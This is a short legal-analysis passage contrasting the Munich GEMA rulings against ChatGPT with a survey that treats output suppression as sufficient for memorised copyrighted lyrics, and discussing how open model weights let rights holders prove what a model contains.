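The Munich rulings contradict Shankar and colleagues' survey, which rates behavioural suppression as sufficient for copyrighted text. In Munich, the copy itself was unlawful, so GEMA didn't have to show that anybody had used ChatGPT to avoid paying for lyrics. Even perfect suppression would have made the copy harder to find but not lawful. The survey's rating applies to an adversary who tries to extract the text through prompts. It is reasonable for that case, and close to how American judges have approached closed models.

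That difficulty may protect developers in practice. GEMA proved what was in the weights from the model's outputs, which it could not have done if a filter had blocked every answer. A rights holder facing a well-filtered closed API would need other evidence, such as token probabilities. Anyone who downloads an open model can look for that evidence on their own computer, so publishing the weights gives rights holders a means to prove what is in them.
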